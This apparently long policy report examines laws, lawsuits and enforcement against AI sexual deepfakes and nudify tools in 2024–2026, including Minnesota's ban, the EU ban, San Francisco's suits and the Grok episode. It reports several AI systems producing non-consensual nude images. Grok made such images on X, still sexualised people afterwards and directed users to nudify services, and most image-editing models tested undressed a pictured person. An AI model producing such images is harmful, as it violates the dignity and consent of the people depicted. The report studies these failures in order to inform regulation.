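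Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for xAI but thinks its lawsuit is right. He compares the new law with Minnesota's older revenge porn statute, which passed the most demanding First Amendment test at the state's supreme court in 2020. The court upheld that statute because it punished only intentional sharing, without consent, of images that the subject could expect to stay private, and because it had seven exemptions, including ones for journalism, medicine and research. The new law has almost none of these limits, although its drafters had the court's ruling to work from.

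The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law regulates a tool, not speech. Courts have treated code for printing guns or breaking copy protection in a similar way. The state argues that laws against sharing come too late because the injury happens when the image is made, and more than half of victims do not know who made it. It also notes that xAI can turn off nudification and keep the rest of its image editor running.

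The state's point about timing is strong, and it exposes a gap in the federal Act. The state is less convincing on satire. Asked about an image of a male politician as a shirtless strongman, it answers that anyone may make one in Photoshop, which seems to concede that making it with AI could break the law. It then says that the realism test exempts all parody. On consent, it says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, which is true but does not explain why the state needs to forbid making one with AI.

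The state also argues that existing laws have failed, because xAI reported suspending over 50,000 accounts and making over 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in 2026 alone. Those figures show heavy misuse, but they are weaker evidence that the federal removal duty has failed, because it was under three months old when the state filed its brief.

The federal judge, Donovan Frank, twice refused to block Minnesota's law. He reasoned that a company facing irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He left the constitutional questions, which he called complex, for later. On 2 October, after the law had been in force for 62 days, the federal appeals court for the region put it on hold while xAI appeals,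 according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

Masnick blames a "rush", and the bill's chief author did tell her colleagues in February that they were "already arriving too late". But a version of the bill had been before the legislature since 2025. It is easier to show that the bill lacks limits than that it was rushed. The near-unanimous vote may partly explain the missing limits, because nobody had to bargain over exceptions.

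European legislators wrote more of the exceptions into the law. The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without their explicit consent. Companies may not supply a system intended to make such material. Businesses and other professional users may not use any system to make it, though accidental results do not count. The AI Act's rules for users exclude purely personal activity, so only other laws, such as criminal law, can apply to a private individual who makes this material. The ban does not cover cartoons, medical imaging, virtual clothes-fitting that exposes nothing, or retouching an existing intimate image without making it more explicit.

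General image generators are harder to regulate, since almost any of them could produce such pictures. The regulation bans a general system only if the result is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards can include filtering outputs, training the model to refuse and acting on reports of abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce it, including when users try to get around them without significant technical modification. xAI says Minnesota should have given this protection to companies that try to prevent abuse.

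The exception makes the law somewhat less certain, because a provider has to judge what "adequate" means. It also leaves a gap for open-weight models. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that someone who strips the safeguards from such a model becomes liable for the result as if it were a new system. This rule is fair to the original developer, but the person it makes liable may be anonymous and outside the EU.

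### Why 2024, and why 2026

The last explanation, that mass-market tools came only after 2022, fits the dates best. Deeptrace found nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online in 2019. The Markup, citing the Associated Press, reports that people posted more than 143,000 new ones in 2023 alone. Cheap tools also changed who the victims were, because by 2023 a single photo of a classmate was enough to make a deepfake.

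South Korea is the main counterexample, since it legislated in 2020, long before Stable Diffusion. But it had its own scandal, the Nth Room case, in which anonymous Telegram users abused hundreds of women and dozens of minors, and sexual deepfakes were part of the abuse. Williams credits the case with a large overhaul of the country's penal code. Deepfakes were also a more familiar problem there, since female K-pop singers appeared in about a quarter of pornographic deepfakes worldwide. Virginia is harder to explain because it had neither cheap tools nor a comparable scandal, but it was the first of fifty states to act, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

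Lawmaking probably took years mainly because lawmakers were slow to recognize the problem. Cheap tools produced more victims, and more of them were ordinary people, until an incident was too large to ignore. Women's lack of political power probably meant that it took a larger incident to make lawmakers act. The old statutes and the election scare seem to have been minor causes of the delay. Section 230 and the First Amendment had more effect on whom the laws covered than on when the first criminal law passed.

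Once lawmakers recognized the problem, how quickly they acted depended on whether a suitable bill was already in progress. EU legislators adopted their ban on 8 July 2026, about six months after the Grok scandal, by adding it to a package meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. Without that package, they would have needed a new proposal.

A scandal and a bill already under negotiation were not always enough to produce a ban. In 2023 fake nude pictures of girls in Spain caused an outcry, as Köver recalls, while EU institutions were still negotiating the original AI Act. They adopted it the following year without a ban. It is easy to identify a focusing event after a law has passed, but the Spanish case must have looked like one in 2023 too.

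## Why enforcement was slow against many small sellers and fast against one company

On 3 January 2026 Reuters reported that the chatbot Grok was flooding X with nearly nude images of real people. Eleven days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos to put real people in revealing clothing. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024 and got his first judgment, against one company, nine and a half months later.

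The harm was much the same in both cases, but the authorities faced different kinds of opponents. To act against a nudify service, someone has to find out who runs it and then establish that a court or regulator has jurisdiction over them. If either step fails, the remaining option is to press the companies the service depends on, such as app stores, payment firms, web hosts and search engines. San Francisco has tried all of these steps, and each has stalled in at least one instance.

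### Finding the operator

San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudify websites on 15 August 2024, according to his office's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). His office had not yet identified the owners of many of the sites and hoped to find their names later, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024).

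Shutting down a site doesn't end the trade either. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, says that operators often buy the same name under several endings, such as .com and .io, so that losing one address does not take them offline. When a site does close, others are ready to take its customers. She describes the trade as a multimillion-dollar industry.

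Police have had more success with users, but mostly when the user gives himself away. They learned of James Strahler, an Ohio man and the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because an adult victim reported threatening messages. They then found evidence of more victims on his phone. He had used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models to make over 700 illicit images. Koltai says investigators can rarely tell which service someone used unless they get access to the person's devices or browser history, so an image found online seldom leads back to the seller.

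*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported in September that Strahler had received 15 years in prison. The Act allows at most three years for publishing an image, and he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, so most of the sentence probably reflects those crimes rather than the new law. The services he used were not defendants in the case.

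In schools, the person who made the image is often easy to find because he is a classmate. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles such cases, told Michigan Public that in most of them both the offenders and the victims were between 14 and 16. He wants schools to call the police at once, as they would for any other child sexual abuse material. But prosecuting one 15-year-old leaves the site he used just as easy for others to find.

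### Getting power over the operator

Even an identified operator may live outside the court's reach. The sites in Chiu's lawsuit were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, according to Fortune (2024), and experts expected the case to face many hurdles. Chiu relied on state and federal laws against deepfake, revenge and child pornography, and on California's unfair competition law, which covers businesses generally.

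By June 2025 ten of the websites were offline. One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to a permanent injunction against running such sites and to a $100,000 penalty, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Internet intermediaries helped the city, the Daily Journal reported in *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). Legal experts in that article warned that the litigation might bring broader First Amendment challenges. A settlement leaves that question open because no judge has to rule on it.

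Progress then slowed. In a later interview with Chiu, the news site Indicator put the total at 22 nudify services sued, two settlements and 11 websites shut down in California. Those websites may still be open elsewhere, since a site can block only Californian visitors. Similarly, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), counts among its successes that some high-risk sites are no longer available to UK internet addresses.

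In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, instead sued a Hong Kong operator in Hong Kong, alleging that it had repeatedly got advertisements for nudify apps past Meta's reviewers. Meta wanted to stop the company from advertising on its platforms, so even a complete victory would leave the apps available elsewhere. Meta could already refuse advertisements without a court, but presumably banning accounts had not worked because the advertiser kept opening new ones.

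The most complete operation so far, against the sexual deepfake publisher CFAKE, required three countries to cooperate. Italian police alerted American investigators to the site, who developed evidence and shared it with the French through the Budapest Convention, a treaty for cooperation on cybercrime. French police ran a parallel investigation, arrested a suspect in Nice the morning after the Americans seized the site's domains, and seized cryptocurrency. The site had published hundreds of thousands of images and videos, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey.

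The Americans could seize the domains without waiting for the French because an American company runs the registry for every address ending in .com. An operator can avoid that power by using an ending run from another country. The case may also have moved faster because the women on CFAKE included heads of state, first ladies, royalty and legislators. Three governments might have been slower to cooperate over a site full of schoolgirls' photos, though we can't tell from one case.

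### The federal regulator's letters

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) checks that platforms remove reported images, and it does not have to prove who made them. In the week before the removal duty began, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of it. On 20 May 2026, one day after the duty began, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, because they appeared to give victims no way to request removal. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation.

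The FTC also wrote that its letter does "not reflect a formal determination" that the company has broken the law. In June the law firm Orrick published a client note titled *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online: Take It Down Act Enforcement In Full Swing* (2026). In late September the FTC was still asking the public for complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No FTC lawsuit or fine under the Act had become public by early December, more than six months after the letters.

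That silence has innocent explanations. Investigations are private until the agency files a case, and some of the 12 companies may have complied or closed. But the law is also poorly suited to nudify services, because the removal duty covers only services that provide a forum for user-generated content, as Orrick notes. A nudify service that shows customers' pictures in a public gallery might qualify, but many others could argue that they do not.

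Even a win on that point would not require a nudify service to stop making and selling images. The duty covers only removal, so the service could satisfy the FTC by adding a complaint form and deleting reported images within 48 hours.

British law has a similar gap. The Online Safety Act mostly does not cover a tool that makes an image for a single customer, but it does require services that publish pornography to keep children out. Ofcom used that requirement to get round the gap, and by January 2026 it had fined a nudify site for not having robust age checks. This is a practical way to penalise an operator, because it's easier to prove that a website has no age check than to prove anything about the pictures its customers made. But a site could in principle avoid that fine by adding robust age checks and continuing to make fake nude images of women for adult customers.

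### The companies in between

Officials who press intermediaries don't have to find the operators of hundreds of nudify services, and there are only a few app stores, card networks and search engines to press. In late August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to the major search engines and payment platforms. According to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*, the attorneys general wanted search engines to show warnings and steer users away from harmful content, and payment platforms to withdraw authorisation from sellers of deepfake pornography. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said these companies were "indirectly part of the ecosystem".

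The weakness of this approach is that the letters were requests, and the recipients had not made any images. An app store or a payment firm can do a great deal, but the law often does not clearly require it to act, so the result depends on how much the company minds the publicity.

App stores are intermediaries that can act quickly but do little unprompted. *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found people could still get nudify apps from both companies' stores by searching for words like "nudify" and "undress", despite both companies' policies. In June Apple tightened its guidelines. Apps without a plan for dealing with content violations could be removed from the store, and egregious or repeated behaviour was grounds for immediate removal, according to *Apple Updates App Store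 Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (MacRumors, 2026).

In July Chiu also sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps marketed as face-swapping tools, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. He argued that the companies were "aiding and abetting" the sale of explicit deepfakes and had collected millions in fees from the apps. According to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), Google said it had deleted all five, along with "hundreds" of others. Apple said it had removed three, was closing their developers' accounts, and was in contact with the developers of four more, who had to fix violations or risk having their apps removed. This leaves one of the eight apps in Apple's store unaccounted for.

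Once someone gave the stores a list, they removed or threatened to remove most of the apps within days. Finding the apps took far longer, and people outside the companies did much of it. Apple says it has proactively rejected many nudify apps, which may well be true, though outsiders can't see the rejections. But ordinary search terms in its store led to apps that Apple says it had always prohibited, so its reviewers were missing some that a researcher could find with a one-word search.

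These apps are hard to police partly because face-swapping has harmless uses, and an app's description will not mention the sexual ones. A reviewer has to test what the app does with a photo of a clothed person, and test it again after each update. Money is also part of the difficulty, because the stores take a share of what users pay inside the apps. Apple's October revision, which mentions non-consensual intimate imagery by name, gives Apple clearer grounds for removing an app that somebody has already found, but it does not make these apps easier to find or change the stores' financial incentive.

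The European Commission's requests of 2 December 2026 put more serious pressure on the intermediaries because they rest on an existing duty. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. It can pursue these companies without identifying any nudify operators. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the new ban against the operators themselves, and they will face the same anonymous owners and foreign addresses that San Francisco did.

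### Grok in January 2026

Governments already knew who ran Grok, and the chatbot's images were in public replies on X. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) gives an almost day-by-day record of what governments did.

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | Paris prosecutors confirm that French authorities will investigate |
| 3 | Reuters publishes its report; India's IT ministry sends X a formal notice |
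| 5 | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain |
| 8 | European Commission orders X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 | X limits Grok's image replies to paying users; three US senators write to Apple and Google |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok, the first country to do so |
| 11 | Malaysia restricts access until X has effective safeguards |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
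| 14 | X announces the wider restriction on editing images of real people; California's governor calls for an investigation of xAI |

The eleven days are counted from the Reuters report, but the abuse began somewhat earlier. Australia's online safety regulator had been receiving complaints about such images since late 2025. Even so, the delay was a matter of weeks.

It is hard to say which of these events led X to act. Within about a week, Ofcom had threatened large fines, two countries had cut off access, and the senators had asked Apple and Google to enforce their terms of service, which could have led to X's removal from their app stores. The blocks seem the most likely main cause, because they hurt X immediately and Malaysia had said what would end its restriction, but the other threats could have been much more expensive. X may also simply have been responding to the bad publicity.

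Most of the governments that moved first used laws they already had, so they did not have to wait for a law about AI. India cited its Information Technology Act of 2000 and rules from 2021. Malaysia cited a communications law from 1998 that bans sending grossly offensive or obscene content. The Commission extended an order about X's algorithms that it had issued the year before, and Canada's privacy commissioner expanded an investigation that was already open.

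The United States is a useful comparison because the company and the evidence were the same. As of their last update on 16 January, Hendrix and Jahangir had found no official response from any US regulatory agency. Senator Ted Cruz called the images "a clear violation" of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which he had sponsored, but the Act's duty on platforms would not take effect for another four months. Federal prosecutors could already use the Act's criminal offence against people who published such images. The first official move against xAI itself came from California.

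The political pressure was also unusual. The British prime minister called the images disgraceful in a broadcast interview, and the minister responsible said she expected an update from Ofcom in "days, not weeks". Ministers rarely press a regulator to act quickly against an obscure website. Elon Musk's fame and his quarrels with several of these governments probably sped up the response, though having one well-known owner also helps make a company easy to find and put pressure on.

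### A quick product change and a slow sanction

Ofcom welcomed X's restriction on 15 January and kept its investigation open. Nearly eleven months later, it has not imposed a fine or published a provisional finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with a narrower scope. Ofcom had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X, a problem unrelated to Grok. X fixed it at once, and Ofcom set aside its inquiry into X's duties towards children to concentrate on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent.

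The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom itself describes an earlier stage, in which it is still gathering evidence and examining whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that X failed to comply. If Ofcom finds such grounds, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond in full before reaching a final decision. It promised another update by the end of the year.

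The case is slow mainly because Ofcom has to gather evidence and follow a fair process, not because it is reluctant to act. Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information in the week after it opened the case, and its researchers planned to test X and Grok themselves in February and March, according to the tracking site Digital Policy Alert. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and a company facing that will contest every procedural mistake. In February Ofcom said that such investigations typically take months and that a fair process makes decisions "stick".

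The offence of creating a sexual deepfake, or asking someone to create one, took effect on 6 February, almost eight months after it became law and too late to cover most of the Grok images. In September Ofcom gave technology companies a few weeks to introduce safeguards against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes.

The product changed 11 days after the Reuters report, while 11 months after the report there has still been no sanction. Judged by sanctions, Ofcom has been slower against X than San Francisco was against Briver. But the product change reduced what users could do, and it would be strange to call the response slow because the company gave way before it was punished. The threat of a sanction may have helped bring about the change.

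A quick change can be incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when asked, even when users said that the people in them had not consented. A final decision with a fine is one of the few ways to make a company complete the change.

### What a fast response needed

Grok had one identifiable provider, and governments already had legal powers over it. The evidence was public, so nobody needed a warrant to see it. The company also controlled the running model, so it could change what the chatbot did everywhere with one decision.

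The other cases suggest that each of these mattered. The clearest evidence on legal powers comes from Ofcom. The same provider offered the same Grok model through X and through a separate website and app, and the harm was the same on both. Ofcom could investigate X, but it said in February that it was unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and publishers of pornography. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time can fall outside all three, and images it makes without searching the internet are generally not covered unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other.

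DeepNude's maker withdrew the app within a day of the first news report, faster than X acted, but people who already had copies could keep using them because the model ran on their own computers. The operator of a nudify website runs the model and could shut it off almost immediately, but enforcers first have to find the operator and give them a reason to do it.

Undressing people was one of Grok's many features, so xAI could drop it and keep its business. A nudify service can't do that, because undressing people is its business. Pressure works best on a company with something else to lose, which is one reason letters to Apple and Google led to quick removals while many of the sellers remained anonymous.

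The table compares the three kinds of case. For open-weight models, it covers the usual situation, where people run copies on their own machines.

| Condition | Grok on X | Nudify service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identifiable provider | yes | often hidden, and easily replaced | the developer is known, but not the people who run copies |
| Powers already in law | yes in several countries, but in Britain not over the standalone service | partial, and often only over a neighbouring problem such as age checks | laws against sharing apply to users; few duties reach the developer after release |
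| Public evidence | yes, in public replies | the service is visible, but most images go to the customer | only if somebody posts the image |
| Control of the running model | yes, the company | yes, the operator | no, each user has a copy |

An open-weight model removes the fourth condition. Even if a regulator summoned the developer on the first day, with perfect evidence and full legal powers, the developer would have nothing to switch off. The first and third conditions are weaker too, because the images are made by an unknown person on a home computer, and nobody else sees them until that person shares them.

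Some intermediaries remain even then, because most people get modified models from a few hosting sites, which can delete them. But users can move the models to another host, as Civitai's ban showed. Hosting sites can therefore make a model harder to find, which may be enough to stop a curious teenager but not somebody who already has the file.

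## What changed once the rules applied

The rules and lawsuits of 2024 to 2026 closed some well-known sites, pushed nudify apps out of ordinary app-store searches and largely stopped Grok from making undressed images of women in public replies on X. Nobody has yet shown that these measures reduced the number of sexual deepfakes or the number of people who appear in them.

It is hard to tell whether the rules have reduced the abuse, partly because people make most of these images in private. Researchers instead count what they can see, such as forum posts, website visits and search results, and any of these can fall while the abuse continues elsewhere. Most of the rules are also very new. The American removal duty is under seven months old, and the EU ban is three days old.

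### A new law and a closed site

On 28 April 2025 the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had already indicated he would sign. A week later MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. According to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), its operators wrote that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently, that they had lost data and that they would not relaunch. Nobody has confirmed that the vote led the provider to withdraw.

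In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) treated the vote and the closure as a single event and looked for its effect on three other sites. Two are unnamed in the paper: Website A, a forum with a section for deepfakes, and Website B, an image board where users tag their uploads. The third is 4chan's board for "adult requests". In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

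The researchers used a method called synthetic control to compare the deepfake section of a site with ordinary pornography on the same site. They looked for a weighted mix of the other sections whose weekly activity had closely matched the deepfake section's since November 2024. After the event, the mix provides an estimate of what the deepfake section's activity would have been without it, and the gap between the two is the estimated effect. To see whether a gap was unusual, they repeated the procedure on each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected, and ranked the sections by how sharply each departed from its own mix.

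| Site and section | Weekly measure | Average gap above or below the mix | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
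| Website B, "Fakes" | posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

These gaps are large. The gap on Website A is about half of the section's average weekly posts over the whole study, and the gap on 4chan is about a third. The p-value is the rank divided by the number of sections compared, so with only ten boards, the 4chan p-value could not have been below 0.1, however large the rise.

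The two null results come from Website B. Posts tagged "Fakes" grew about as much as the mix predicted. Posts tagged "Celebrities" fell below the prediction, though not by an unusual amount, and this shortfall was the only change in the direction legislators wanted. Users choose their own tags, so some may have just stopped using a label that drew attention to a real person.

The study is good evidence that the vote and the closure did not cause a large, immediate fall in activity on these three sites, but much weaker evidence that they caused the rise. Activity on Website A began to diverge from its mix in mid-March, more than a month before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law, or that a British deadline on 16 March for sites to assess their risks under the Online Safety Act played a part. When they moved the start of the event back to that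 date, the gap in posts was about the same, at 762.7 a week.

Better software could also explain the rise, as good open-weight video models were spreading that year. Such software would increase posting in deepfake sections but not in ordinary pornography sections, so comparison with a mix of ordinary sections cannot correct for it. The 4chan data are further complicated by an incident that took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote.

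They interpret the rise as activity moving from one site to another. That probably happened to some extent, since MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. But MrDeepfakes averaged fewer than 200 posts a week over its life, about 49,000 in total, while Website A alone gained more than 700. Unless MrDeepfakes was much busier at the end, its former users cannot account for most of the rise.

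The data end on 30 September 2025. By then publishing a sexual deepfake had been a federal crime for 19 weeks, but the first conviction came six months later, and platforms' duty to remove deepfakes began more than seven months later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore measured how people reacted to the new law and a site's closure, not to enforcement. Their closest precedent has the same limit. In 2018 Congress passed a law against online sex trafficking, and two large sex-advertising sites closed within two weeks. Other researchers found that the number of advertisements increased within months, as did visits to offshore sites.

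### Reporting forms and removals

On 19 May 2026, the day the removal duty began, 15 of 16 large platforms had some way to report a sexual deepfake, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. The exception was Apple's App Store. This was quick compliance, and Meta said it had complied for months. But the check covered only whether a form existed. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's seemed to require an account, which a victim may not have.

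An earlier experiment gives some reason to expect the duty to work. In the experiment, described in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), researchers reported AI-generated nudes to X, some as breaches of copyright and some as breaches of X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed the images far more quickly when the report cited copyright. A platform may have to pay if it ignores a valid copyright notice, but not if it ignores its own policy. The TAKE IT DOWN Act now penalizes platforms for ignoring reports of intimate images too, so repeating the experiment today would be a good test of the Act.

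Platforms could supply better evidence by including TAKE IT DOWN requests in their transparency reports, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges. Even complete figures would need careful reading, because a rise in removals could mean that more victims know about the form, that platforms respond better, or that there are more images to remove.

### Visits to nudify services

Nudify services are easier to track than forums because commercial firms estimate how many people visit a website, but the available figures don't form a trend. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) and Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) each counted visits to ten leading sites, and their totals differ greatly.

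| Source | Period | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | September 2023 | unique visitors to 34 services | over 24 million |
| Indicator | October 2025 | visits to ten leading sites | over 10 million |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to February 2026 | visits to ten leading sites | 161 million, or about 54 million a month |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to March 2026 | unique visitors to 181 sites | about 40 million a month |
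| Mantzarlis | October 2026 | visits to ten leading sites | over 38 million |

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online harm, probably had a different list of sites in its top ten, because it included face-swapping and general image-editing sites that lacked safeguards. The table seems to show traffic growing fivefold in two months in the winter of 2025 and then falling by almost a third, but visits to the same kind of site are unlikely to have grown that fast.

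In the evidence here, only Indicator compared similar sites over time. It found that visits to the ten sites it tracked barely changed, rising 4% in the six months to October 2025, a period that included the signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Nobody has estimated what traffic would have been without the law, so the small rise might still be a success if visits would otherwise have doubled.

Britain offers a clearer test, because its age-check rule for pornographic sites had applied since 25 July 2025. On 1 April 2026, eight months later, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested 181 sites and could open 163 of them from the UK. Two of the 163, about 1%, complied by having a real age check. Another 61 asked visitors to click a button to confirm their age, and 100 asked nothing. The 18 sites that did not open may have blocked British users because of the law, or may have been unavailable for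 an unrelated reason.

On the morning the EU's ban began to apply, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Their main precaution appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that the person in the photo had consented. He and a colleague uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites, and none refused it because of its content. Eight began undressing the person without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

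An audit on the ban's first day can't measure its effect. The traffic figures are from October, before the ban applied, and no authority had had time to investigate or fine anyone. One of the ten sites was unreachable, but without an earlier check it's unclear whether the ban was the reason. The audit does provide a baseline for anyone who repeats the tests in six months.

The test picture also has a limit, because it shows an invented person and the ban protects identifiable people who have not consented. A site that accepts the picture hasn't necessarily broken the law, though a checkbox seems unlikely to stop anyone from uploading a classmate's photo. Testing with real photos of people who had not agreed would repeat the abuse. Mantzarlis therefore suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or set up legally protected tests with photos donated for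 the purpose.

### Where pressure worked, and where the users went

App stores are among the clearest successes. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still find nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores by searching for common terms. By June, the same searches no longer returned them. Some apps stayed available under a different description, since San Francisco's complaint in July concerned apps marketed for face-swapping. Apple and Google also removed 43 face-swap apps after Indicator reported that people could use them to make sexual deepfakes.

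Grok is another. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked the chatbot to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between late December and 11 January. After X restricted the feature, there were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Some of the fall would have happened anyway as the craze passed. But Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling these requests on X, so the number of new images there probably fell even more than the number of requests.

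Some of the people who asked Grok may have gone to other services. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a Graphika report on how nudify services promote themselves, Patane found X users asking Grok which app had made an image or which was best. Grok named services and linked to them. Patane gives no figure for how often this happened, so the report shows only that people could find nudify services through Grok.

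In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized the domains of 12 websites that showed sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). Fewer strangers will come across the images, which benefits those people even if the operators open another site. The district attorney declined to say whether he would charge anyone (Greig, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, 2026).

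Search engines can still return results from a site months after it has been shut down. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites in late September for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members, 46 of them women, were "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. Google still returned results from CFAKE for ten of the 50, almost four months after American authorities had seized the site.

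The 50 members fall into overlapping categories. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were live online. For 22, the audit found pages that put the politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudify tool. For 37, a search result led to nothing the researchers could find, and the content may have been deleted or may never have existed. The figure of 50 therefore overstates how many members had images online that anyone could view, but the audit would also have missed any image that did not carry the politician's name. The audit provides little evidence about the EU ban, which had not yet started.

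Pressure from payment firms has had mixed results. Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Civitai had a large legitimate business to protect. Nudify services have instead changed how they take payment. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 of them closely, it found that some checkouts that looked like ordinary card payments were settled in cryptocurrency, and at least four services accepted a messaging app's own currency. Prices also suggest that the pressure has had little effect, since an image can cost as little as $1 and the first few are usually free.

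Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on advertisements for nudify apps, but it ran more than 25,000 that year, and at least 4,431 more appeared after 4 December, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026). Patane found that the advertisers had replaced words like "undress" with hints such as "spicy" or "bring to life". Even a perfect ban on advertisements and search results would not stop regular customers from visiting the sites, because just over half the visits to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's top ten were direct.

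### The tools kept coming

Anyone looking for a nudify tool in 2026 could also find one on Hugging Face. Besides models, the site hosts "Spaces", free demonstrations that people can use in a browser without installing anything. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the code of the most popular Spaces for generating media. Only 3% checked what the model produced, and none checked what the user had asked for or uploaded. Bouchaud and Semenzin then prompted nine leading image-editing models to undress an AI-generated person, without trying to get around refusals, and seven did so.

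To learn what people used such tools for, they also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Of these, 73% were sexual. About three in five of all requests, or 83% of the sexual ones, were attempts to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded photo, nearly always a woman. Another 6.7% of the sexual requests involved a minor. Only 3.6% concerned someone recognisable.

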